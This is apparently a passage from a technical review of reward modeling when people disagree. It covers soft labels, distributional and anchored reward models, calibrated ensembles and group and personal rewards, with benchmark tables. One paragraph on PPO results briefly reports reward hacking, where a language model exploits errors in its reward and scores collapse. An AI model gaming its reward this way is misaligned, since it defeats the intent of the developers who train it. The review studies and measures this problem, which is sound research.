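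In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared the preferences of 21 model judges on 50,013 pairs of responses. On 23 percent of the pairs, at least a third of the judges that picked a winner chose the less popular response. Judges mostly agreed about which response was clearer or more detailed, even when they chose different winners. They differed in how much weight they gave these qualities, and each judge's weights were stable across the two halves of the data. Different models therefore have something like stable tastes of their own, and sampling one model repeatedly can't reproduce the differences between them.

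It is less clear whether those tastes are distributed like people's. Cao and colleagues asked seven people to judge 21 pairs on which the models had disagreed. The people disagreed too. Two raters agreed 57.6 percent of the time, between the rates for a 5–2 vote and a 6–1 vote. But the study included only two control pairs, too few to show that people disagree less when models agree.

Different models can also make the same mistakes. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026), three judges all contradicted the human vote on 15.8 percent of pairs, compared with an expected 3.5 percent if each judge had disagreed with the vote independently. Each pair had only one human vote, so some of these cases may come from users with unusual preferences. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which concerns advertisements in chatbot responses, a majority vote of eight judges predicted human preferences about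 as well as the best single judge, and less well than a small model trained on human preferences.

### Validating a synthetic margin

The evidence lacks a comparison of synthetic and human votes on the same pairs. Even *Judging with Confidence* (2025), which trains judges to predict a distribution of preferences, takes its targets from repeated votes by Gemini-2.5-Flash, because most datasets have too few raters per pair.

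Enough human data exist for a first attempt. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* has already converted the individual votes in HelpSteer2, MultiPref and HelpSteer3 into vote shares. It discards pairs with an exact 50/50 split, which a validation would need to put back. Small panels needn't bias the comparison if researchers use the fraction of rater pairs that disagree. When v of n raters choose A, this is

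2v(n − v) / (n(n − 1))

Even with only four raters, the share of rater pairs that disagree equals 2p(1 − p) on average, where p is the share of the rater population that prefers a given response. Researchers could compare this rate with 2q(1 − q), where q is the model's share for the same response, after showing the model each pair of responses in both orders to cancel any preference for the first or second position. They should also check whether p and q favour the same response, since a simulated panel that unanimously picks the wrong response has the same disagreement rate as one that unanimously picks the right one.

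A smaller set of pairs with many votes each would give more reliable vote shares. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) shows that this is feasible, with 288 participants each judging ten of 50 pairs of arguments, giving about 58 votes per pair. A language-model judge matched the majority on 72 percent of the pairs, and its choices correlated with the share of people who preferred each argument. These results are encouraging, but the study covers one topic and tests the judge's choices, not the spread of its votes.

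Model votes and human votes have to be compared separately for each type of prompt, because they could correlate well across a mixed dataset just by both being unanimous on factual questions and divided on open-ended ones. A developer could get the same margin without synthetic votes by labelling each prompt as single-answer or multiple-answer. For synthetic votes to be worth collecting, their margin should identify which pairs divide people within the multiple-answer prompts, for refusals and differences in length as well as for metaphors.

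## Training experiments with soft labels, reward distributions and several reward models

Developers who have several human votes on each pair can train on the split itself, without synthetic judgements or a margin. The simplest method uses a soft label s, the share of votes for response A. The Bradley-Terry loss is then lowest when the predicted probability that A is preferred equals s, as it would be if the model were trained on many separate votes. If the label were the majority vote instead, the loss would keep falling as the reward gap widened.

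Four raters can't split 60/40, so a soft label from a small panel is only an estimate of the preference share. This does little harm when the model learns from many similar pairs. For a reward gap g and soft label s, the slope of the loss is σ(g) − s. Because this slope is linear in s, and s equals the preference share on average, the panels' errors tend to cancel out.

### Soft labels compared with majority votes

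*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* compares the two kinds of label on MultiPref, HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 and PersonalLLM, a dataset whose votes come from ten reward models instead of people. The table shows the trained models' results on PPE-P, a benchmark of human choices between chatbot responses. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the recorded choice (1 or 0). Lower is better, and a model that always predicts 0.50 scores 0.25.

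| Training data | Model size | Accuracy, majority votes | Accuracy, soft labels | Brier, majority votes | Brier, soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 1B | 56.2% | 55.6% | 0.288 | 0.248 |
| HelpSteer2 | 1B | 57.4% | 57.3% | 0.241 | 0.241 |
| HelpSteer3 | 1B | 59.0% | 59.0% | 0.291 | 0.276 |
| PersonalLLM | 1B | 58.5% | 57.5% | 0.310 | 0.262 |
| MultiPref | 8B | 59.9% | 60.4% | 0.275 | 0.234 |
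| HelpSteer2 | 8B | 60.0% | 60.4% | 0.235 | 0.248 |

Soft labels made little difference to accuracy. They improved the Brier score in four of the six comparisons and worsened it in one. Four of the six models trained on majority votes predicted worse than a constant 0.50, compared with two of those trained on soft labels. Soft labels showed no benefit on HelpSteer2, possibly because its public release leaves out many dissenting ratings.

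The Brier score can reveal something about preference shares even when each test pair has only one recorded choice. Suppose a share p of users would choose A, one random user makes the recorded choice, and the model predicts q. The expected score is

(q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second part is the same for every model, so the difference between two models' scores equals the difference in their squared distances from the preference share. If PPE-P's choices are typical of its users, soft labels reduced this squared distance by 0.041 for the 8B model trained on MultiPref.

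Some of that gain may come from generally lower confidence. When Zhang and colleagues trained on every rater's label instead of the majority label, the average probability that the model assigned to its preferred response fell from 0.79 to 0.67 on MultiPref pairs where the raters agreed. The model got no better at telling contested pairs from agreed ones. A developer could lower a majority-trained model's confidence in much the same way by dividing all its rewards by a constant. Soft labels therefore seem to correct a reward model's overall confidence more than they teach it which pairs people disagree on.

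Experiments with simpler classifiers are a little more encouraging. *Crowd-Calibrator* (2024) trained text classifiers on subjective tasks and found that soft labels slightly improved calibration and had little effect on accuracy. The soft-label models also made low-confidence predictions more often, especially on texts that annotators had labelled differently.

Developers can also keep the votes separate, which gives the same expected loss as a soft label. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) found that cycling through the individual votes worked better than training on the vote share for a set of photographs with only a few votes each. The two methods did equally well when the full distribution of votes was available. MultiPref has four votes per pair and HelpSteer2 three to five, so the finding could apply to them, but photographs are very different from chatbot responses.

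Graded labels may also help a model generalise. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) proves that they reduce Rademacher complexity, a measure of how easily a class of models can fit random labels. The proof assumes that the labels match the population's preferences on average.

### What an even split hides

Two responses get the same reward whether raters are evenly split between them or indifferent. A chatbot could safely give either response to people who hardly care, but either one would annoy half of a strongly divided group. To tell these cases apart, a reward model has to predict how much people's opinions of a response vary as well as how good they find it on average.

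Distributional reward models attempt this. The version by Zhang and colleagues gives each response a mean reward μ and a standard deviation, and treats a rater's opinion as a random draw from the normal distribution with those values. It works as follows:

- The model predicts a mean and a standard deviation for A and for B.
- The difference between a rater's two opinions then also follows a normal distribution, with mean μ(A) − μ(B).
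- A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference for A, and anything larger as a clear preference for A. The same limits apply to B in the other direction.
- The area under the curve in each region is the predicted share of raters who will give that label.
- Training adjusts the means and standard deviations to bring these shares closer to the raters' actual labels.

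Suppose the river's mean is 0.5 above the weaver's. The predicted labels depend heavily on the standard deviation of the difference:

| Label | Standard deviation 1 | Standard deviation 3 |
|---|---|---|
| River clearly better | 16% | 37% |
| River slightly better | 34% | 13% |
| Tie | 34% | 13% |
| Weaver slightly better | 14% | 12% |
| Weaver clearly better | 2% | 25% |

Half the raters prefer the river in both columns, but only the second column has many people with strong preferences on each side.

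During training, Zhang and colleagues also account for a rater's tendency to like similar responses to a similar degree. They estimate this correlation by multiplying the share of raters who called a tie by a constant they tune. A higher correlation makes the difference between a rater's opinions of the two responses less variable.

They flag contested pairs by computing |μ(A) − μ(B)| minus a constant times the sum of the two standard deviations. A low value means the average opinions of A and B are close together compared with the spread of opinions about each.

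They also trained a classifier on the helpfulness scores that HelpSteer2's raters gave to individual responses. It predicts the fraction of raters who would give each score from 1 to 5. To measure how divisive a response is, they multiply the predicted fractions for 1 and 5. A response that gets only 3s and one that gets half 1s and half 5s both average 3, but the first has a product of 0 and the second 0.25. A normal distribution can't represent the second response's scores well because it always peaks in the middle.

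### How well these models find contested pairs

A test pair counted as contested if some raters clearly preferred one response and others clearly preferred the other. AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a random contested pair as more contested than a random pair that raters agreed on, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Reward model | Training labels | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
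|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward | Majority vote | 0.663 | 0.458 | 0.683 | 0.482 |
| Single reward | Every rater's choice | 0.648 | 0.438 | 0.678 | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance, earlier method | Every rater's choice | 0.533 | 0.549 | 0.574 | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, Zhang and colleagues | Every rater's graded choice | 0.664 | 0.615 | 0.684 | 0.582 |
| Five rating levels | Every rater's score | – | – | 0.659 | 0.648 |

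The earlier method, from Siththaranjan and colleagues, uses only which response won and treats a rater's opinions of the two responses as independent. On MultiPref, it was barely more accurate than guessing. The new version was as accurate as a model that gives a single reward, and was much better at finding contested pairs.

About 11 percent of MultiPref pairs are contested in this sense, so the 500 test pairs should include around 55, which gives each AUROC a standard error of about 0.04. The rise from 0.458 to 0.615 is unlikely to be due to chance, but the smaller gain on HelpSteer2 is less certain. At an AUROC of 0.615, the model still ranks an uncontested pair as more contested than a contested one almost four times in ten.

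The comparison somewhat favours the distributional models, because Zhang and colleagues tuned their constant on 500 development examples but fixed the rule for single rewards in advance. That rule predicts that raters disagree about a pair of responses when the gap between the two rewards is narrow. For Nemotron, a 70-billion-parameter reward model, the rule had an AUROC of 0.400 on MultiPref, so the opposite rule would have reached 0.600.

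Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers could use the flags to remove contested pairs from RLHF training or treat them differently. They didn't train a language model this way, so it's unclear whether a detector of this quality would help.

### The identification problem

Graded labels turn out to be important. If a dataset records only the winner of each comparison, a model that predicts a mean and a standard deviation for each response can fit it in many ways. With independent opinions, the predicted preference share is

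P(A beats B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²))

where s is the standard deviation and Φ(z) is the fraction of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. If the means differ by 1 and both standard deviations are 1, the share is Φ(1/√2), or 76 percent. If the means differ by 2 and both standard deviations are 2, it is again 76 percent. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* points out that multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number never changes a prediction, so no quantity of winner-only labels can fix the scale.

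When the two means are equal, the formula gives 50 percent whatever the standard deviations are. We therefore can't tell from an even split on one pair whether people are indifferent or strongly divided, which is the distinction the extra output was meant to capture. Only votes on other pairs can provide that information.

The graded version avoids the scale problem because its limits of 0.5 and 1.5 are fixed. In the example above, doubling the means and standard deviations would raise the predicted share of raters who find A clearly better from 36 to 57 percent, and we could check the labels to see which figure was right. This check depends on raters using "clearly" and "slightly" in roughly the same way.

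The paper's own solution is to add two anchor labels to each response, which record whether its quality exceeds a low threshold and whether it exceeds a high one. In effect, they sort responses into bad, normal and good. Let z₁ and z₂ be the values at which Φ gives the probabilities of passing the low threshold τ₁ and the high threshold τ₂. Then

s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂)

μ = τ₁ + s · z₁

The two thresholds give two equations, which are enough to solve for the mean and the standard deviation. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1. If 69 percent of people place the river above the low threshold and 31 percent place it above the high one, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 1. If the figures are 60 and 40 percent, the mean is still 0.5 but the standard deviation is about 2, because more people hold extreme views.

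In the experiments, however, the anchors came from models rather than people. An existing Skywork reward model or one of two DeepSeek language models scored every response, and the researchers placed the thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles of those scores. Each response therefore received one fixed answer per threshold. A model that could predict the scorer perfectly would not need to give a response a wide spread, however much people disagreed about it. The anchors determine the standard deviation, but that standard deviation partly measures uncertainty about a machine's score.

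### Results with anchors

The next table covers the 1-billion-parameter models and uses anchors from the Skywork model. RewardBench is a standard test of whether a reward model gives the better of two responses a higher score.

| Training data | RewardBench: soft labels | RewardBench: mean and variance | RewardBench: with anchors | PPE-P: soft labels | PPE-P: mean and variance | PPE-P: with anchors |
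|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 44.7% | 48.1% | 67.0% | 55.6% | 56.8% | 56.8% |
| HelpSteer2 | 72.2% | 68.7% | 74.9% | 57.3% | 56.3% | 57.4% |
| HelpSteer3 | 69.1% | 65.7% | 71.6% | 59.0% | 58.0% | 60.2% |
| PersonalLLM | 71.3% | 70.6% | 71.7% | 57.5% | 57.8% | 58.8% |

Predicting a variance without anchors didn't reliably improve on predicting a single reward. Adding anchors helped on all four datasets, but the gain over soft labels on human choices was at most 1.3 points. In the 3-billion-parameter models, anchors also weakened the strong correlation between predicted means and standard deviations, so the standard deviation added more information beyond the mean.

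The extra information in the anchors could explain much of the gain. The Skywork model scores 93.1 percent on RewardBench and 66.5 percent on PPE-P, well above every model in the table, and models trained on its judgements may pick up some of its ability. A fair control would give a single-reward model the same anchors, but the comparison doesn't include one. Copying can't explain all of the gain, though. An 8B model trained on MultiPref with anchors from the smaller DeepSeek model scored 83.1 percent on RewardBench, above both the DeepSeek model's 81.7 percent and the soft-label model's 72.6 percent.

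The paper also tested the rewards on a small Llama language model, using reward models trained on MultiPref. It used best-of-N selection, where the language model writes N responses and the reward model picks one, and PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that trains the language model to write responses the reward model scores highly. UltraRM then scored the resulting responses to 500 prompts.

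The anchored models selected better responses than the others and stayed stable during PPO. Scores fell quickly when the reward came from majority votes or from a variance without anchors. The paper attributes this to reward hacking, where a language model exploits errors in its reward. Scores didn't fall as quickly with the single reward trained on soft labels, which is a point in favour of the method that needs the least compute in the comparison.

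Best-of-N selection also improved when the researchers ranked responses by a low quantile of the predicted reward, which penalises a large standard deviation. If the standard deviation measured disagreement, this rule would steer a chatbot away from responses that some people love and others hate. UltraRM can't show whether that happened, because it gives each response a single score that doesn't reflect how much people disagree about it.

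### Distributions with more than one peak

Two models from 2026 allow distributions that aren't bell-shaped. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* gives each response a probability for every rating on a fixed scale. The chance that response A beats response B is the chance that a rating drawn for A exceeds one drawn for B. The model can put half its probability near the bottom of the scale and half near the top, as the five-level classifier can, but it learns from comparisons instead of individual scores.

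The training does little to encourage this, however. With one winner per pair, the loss keeps falling as the winner's probability moves to the top rating and the loser's to the bottom. A second version uses labels of good, normal and bad to keep ratings in the right part of the scale. With a 32-billion-parameter base, it averaged 68.9 percent accuracy on three benchmarks, compared with 68.5 without those labels. The benchmarks measure how often the model picks the winner, so they don't show whether a wide or two-peaked distribution matches a split among raters.

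Zhou and colleagues combine several normal distributions, each from a separate output layer that they call an expert. The experts are meant to capture different priorities, such as humour and safety. Each expert's standard deviation represents uncertainty, and a high one reduces how much the expert learns from a pair. Once the experts are trained, a router learns how much weight to give each one for each prompt.

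On RPR, a dataset in which the preferred response can change with the stated criterion, this model was 83.2 percent accurate, compared with 65.9 percent for a single reward. Part of the difference comes from the extra context labels used to train the router. The test covers conflicts between criteria such as clarity and storytelling, so the result doesn't show that the experts match groups of people.

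The formula for combining experts can also distort preference shares, because it sometimes compares one expert's score for the first response with another expert's score for the second. Suppose two equally weighted experts have almost no uncertainty in their scores. One scores the river 1 and the weaver 0, and the other scores them 11 and 10. Both score the river higher, but the combined formula gives it only a 75 percent chance of winning, because one of the four equally likely pairings sets the first expert's 1 for the river against the second's 10 for the weaver.

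### Ensembles that vote like the population

A developer can also keep several complete reward models and train a language model on each. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) gives each reward model one weighted vote on every pair of responses. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if its votes divide in the same proportion as people's. For the metaphors, five equally weighted reward models would match a 60/40 split if three scored the river higher and two scored the weaver higher.

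An ensemble of five language models addresses a problem that soft labels leave in place. A single reward with the correct gap of 0.41 can still lead a language model to produce the river 98 percent of the time when β is 0.1. In the ensemble, three models would favour the river and two the weaver, so choosing one at random for each request would produce roughly a 60/40 split even if every model always gave its favourite. The developer could instead show users several answers or let them choose a model.

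The method needs several votes per pair but no information about who cast them. Halpern and colleagues train the first reward on the vote shares. They then train each new reward on the part of the shares that the existing ensemble gets wrong, and recalculate the weights. Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is computationally intractable in general, but they prove that a small one can come close. For an average squared error of ε, the number of rewards needed grows in proportion to 1/ε.

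They tested ensembles of up to eight rewards, built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama, on MultiPref, HelpSteer2, PersonalLLM and a set of Reddit summaries. Two to four rewards were enough to beat the best possible single reward limited to hard votes, and the gains tapered off at around six. That hypothetical baseline always picks the observed majority on the test pairs. But a hard vote on a 60/40 pair has a squared error of at least 0.16, while a single soft-label model could predict 0.60 and have no error. The result therefore doesn't show that an ensemble predicts how raters split better than a single soft-label model does.

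The main objection is that pairwise shares don't determine what people want from a larger set of responses, as Halpern and colleagues acknowledge. Add a third metaphor, time as a thief, and consider two invented populations:

| | First half ranks | Second half ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Population 1 | River, weaver, thief | Thief, weaver, river |
| Population 2 | Weaver, river, thief | Thief, river, weaver |

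People in both populations split 50/50 on every pair, so an ensemble trained on pairwise shares can't distinguish the two populations, even though the river is the favourite of half the people in the first and of nobody in the second.

An ensemble could also include a reward that reflects extreme views. Halpern and colleagues prove that removing such outliers does limited damage to calibration, but the guarantee is weak for divided populations. A reward counts as an outlier if it disagrees with raters more than β times as often as the best possible reward does, plus an allowance for calibration error. (This β is unrelated to the penalty weight.) Outliers can hold at most 1/(β − 1) of the ensemble's weight, so limiting them to half the weight requires a β of 3. MultiPref's average majority is 63 percent, so even the best reward disagrees with about 37 percent of votes. At a β of 3, a reward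 would have to disagree with more than about 111 percent of votes to count as an outlier, so no reward could qualify.

The published examples suggest that the rewards differ more in style than in values. For a question about whether the Bible is based on facts, five rewards selected five different answers from 100 candidates. All five were cautious and fairly neutral, and differed mainly in length and emphasis. The candidates came from one language model, so they may have included few religious or firmly secular answers.

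### Group rewards and the max-min rule

A developer who knows which group each rater belongs to, or can infer it from the raters' choices, can train a separate reward model for each group. The developer then needs a rule for serving all the groups with one language model. MaxMin-RLHF, a 2024 method, uses the max-min rule, which maximises the average reward of whichever group is worst off.

The only measured result here comes from Zhou and colleagues, who tested a fixed mixture of rewards based on MaxMin-RLHF but not its max-min rule. The mixture helped most on RPR, where the labels contain built-in conflicts. It was 78.4 percent accurate there, compared with 65.9 percent for a single reward. On HelpSteer2 the two were level, at 76.0 and 76.3 percent.

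Halpern and colleagues object that fixed groups hide disagreement among their members, and that very small groups may not supply enough data to train a reward. The max-min rule has a further difficulty, because Bradley-Terry training determines only the gap between two rewards and not their level. Take the earlier example, in which the river's reward gap was 0.85 in group X and −1.39 in group Y. To compare how well off the groups are, the developer has to decide where zero lies for each:

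| Reward set to zero in both groups | What the max-min rule produces |
|---|---|
| The weaver's | Always the weaver |
| The river's | Always the river |
| The average of the two | Each metaphor half the time |

All three choices fit the votes equally well. Applying the rule requires a defensible measure of when one group is worse off than another, and pairwise votes don't provide one.

### Personal rewards

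Training a separate reward for each user avoids combining different people's preferences, but it requires comparisons from every user or a way to infer a person's tastes from a few comparisons. Halpern and colleagues warn that methods that learn from so little data can rest on strong assumptions, and that extreme personalisation could create echo chambers.

Kim and Choi (2026) raise a different objection in *To Go Far, Go Together*. An accurate reward doesn't guarantee good results for a user, because some rewards are harder to optimise than others. A reward model can rank every pair correctly but score the system's current behaviours so similarly that reinforcement learning has little signal to learn from. A similar problem would arise if a user wanted religious condolences and the language model never wrote them, because training can't reinforce a response that never appears.

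Their remedy uses training on other people's rewards as an intermediate step. They train on one user's reward, save the result and check how well every saved version serves each user. Then they pick the worst-served user for whom some saved version already works acceptably, and continue training from the version that suits that user best. At the end, each user gets the saved version that their own reward model scores highest.

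They tested this on simulated robots, with programmed users who preferred particular speeds, heights or levels of energy use. For 12 users who gave error-free feedback on a hopping robot's speed and height, average satisfaction was 0.328, compared with 0.175 when each user's reward was optimised separately. Much of the overall improvement went to users whom ordinary training had served poorly. Programmed users have fixed tastes and contradict themselves only when the researchers add noise, whereas participants in the three-day retest repeated only 68 percent of their choices. Researchers would have to learn a personal reward for a chatbot from similarly changeable judgements, without other raters' votes to average out the noise.
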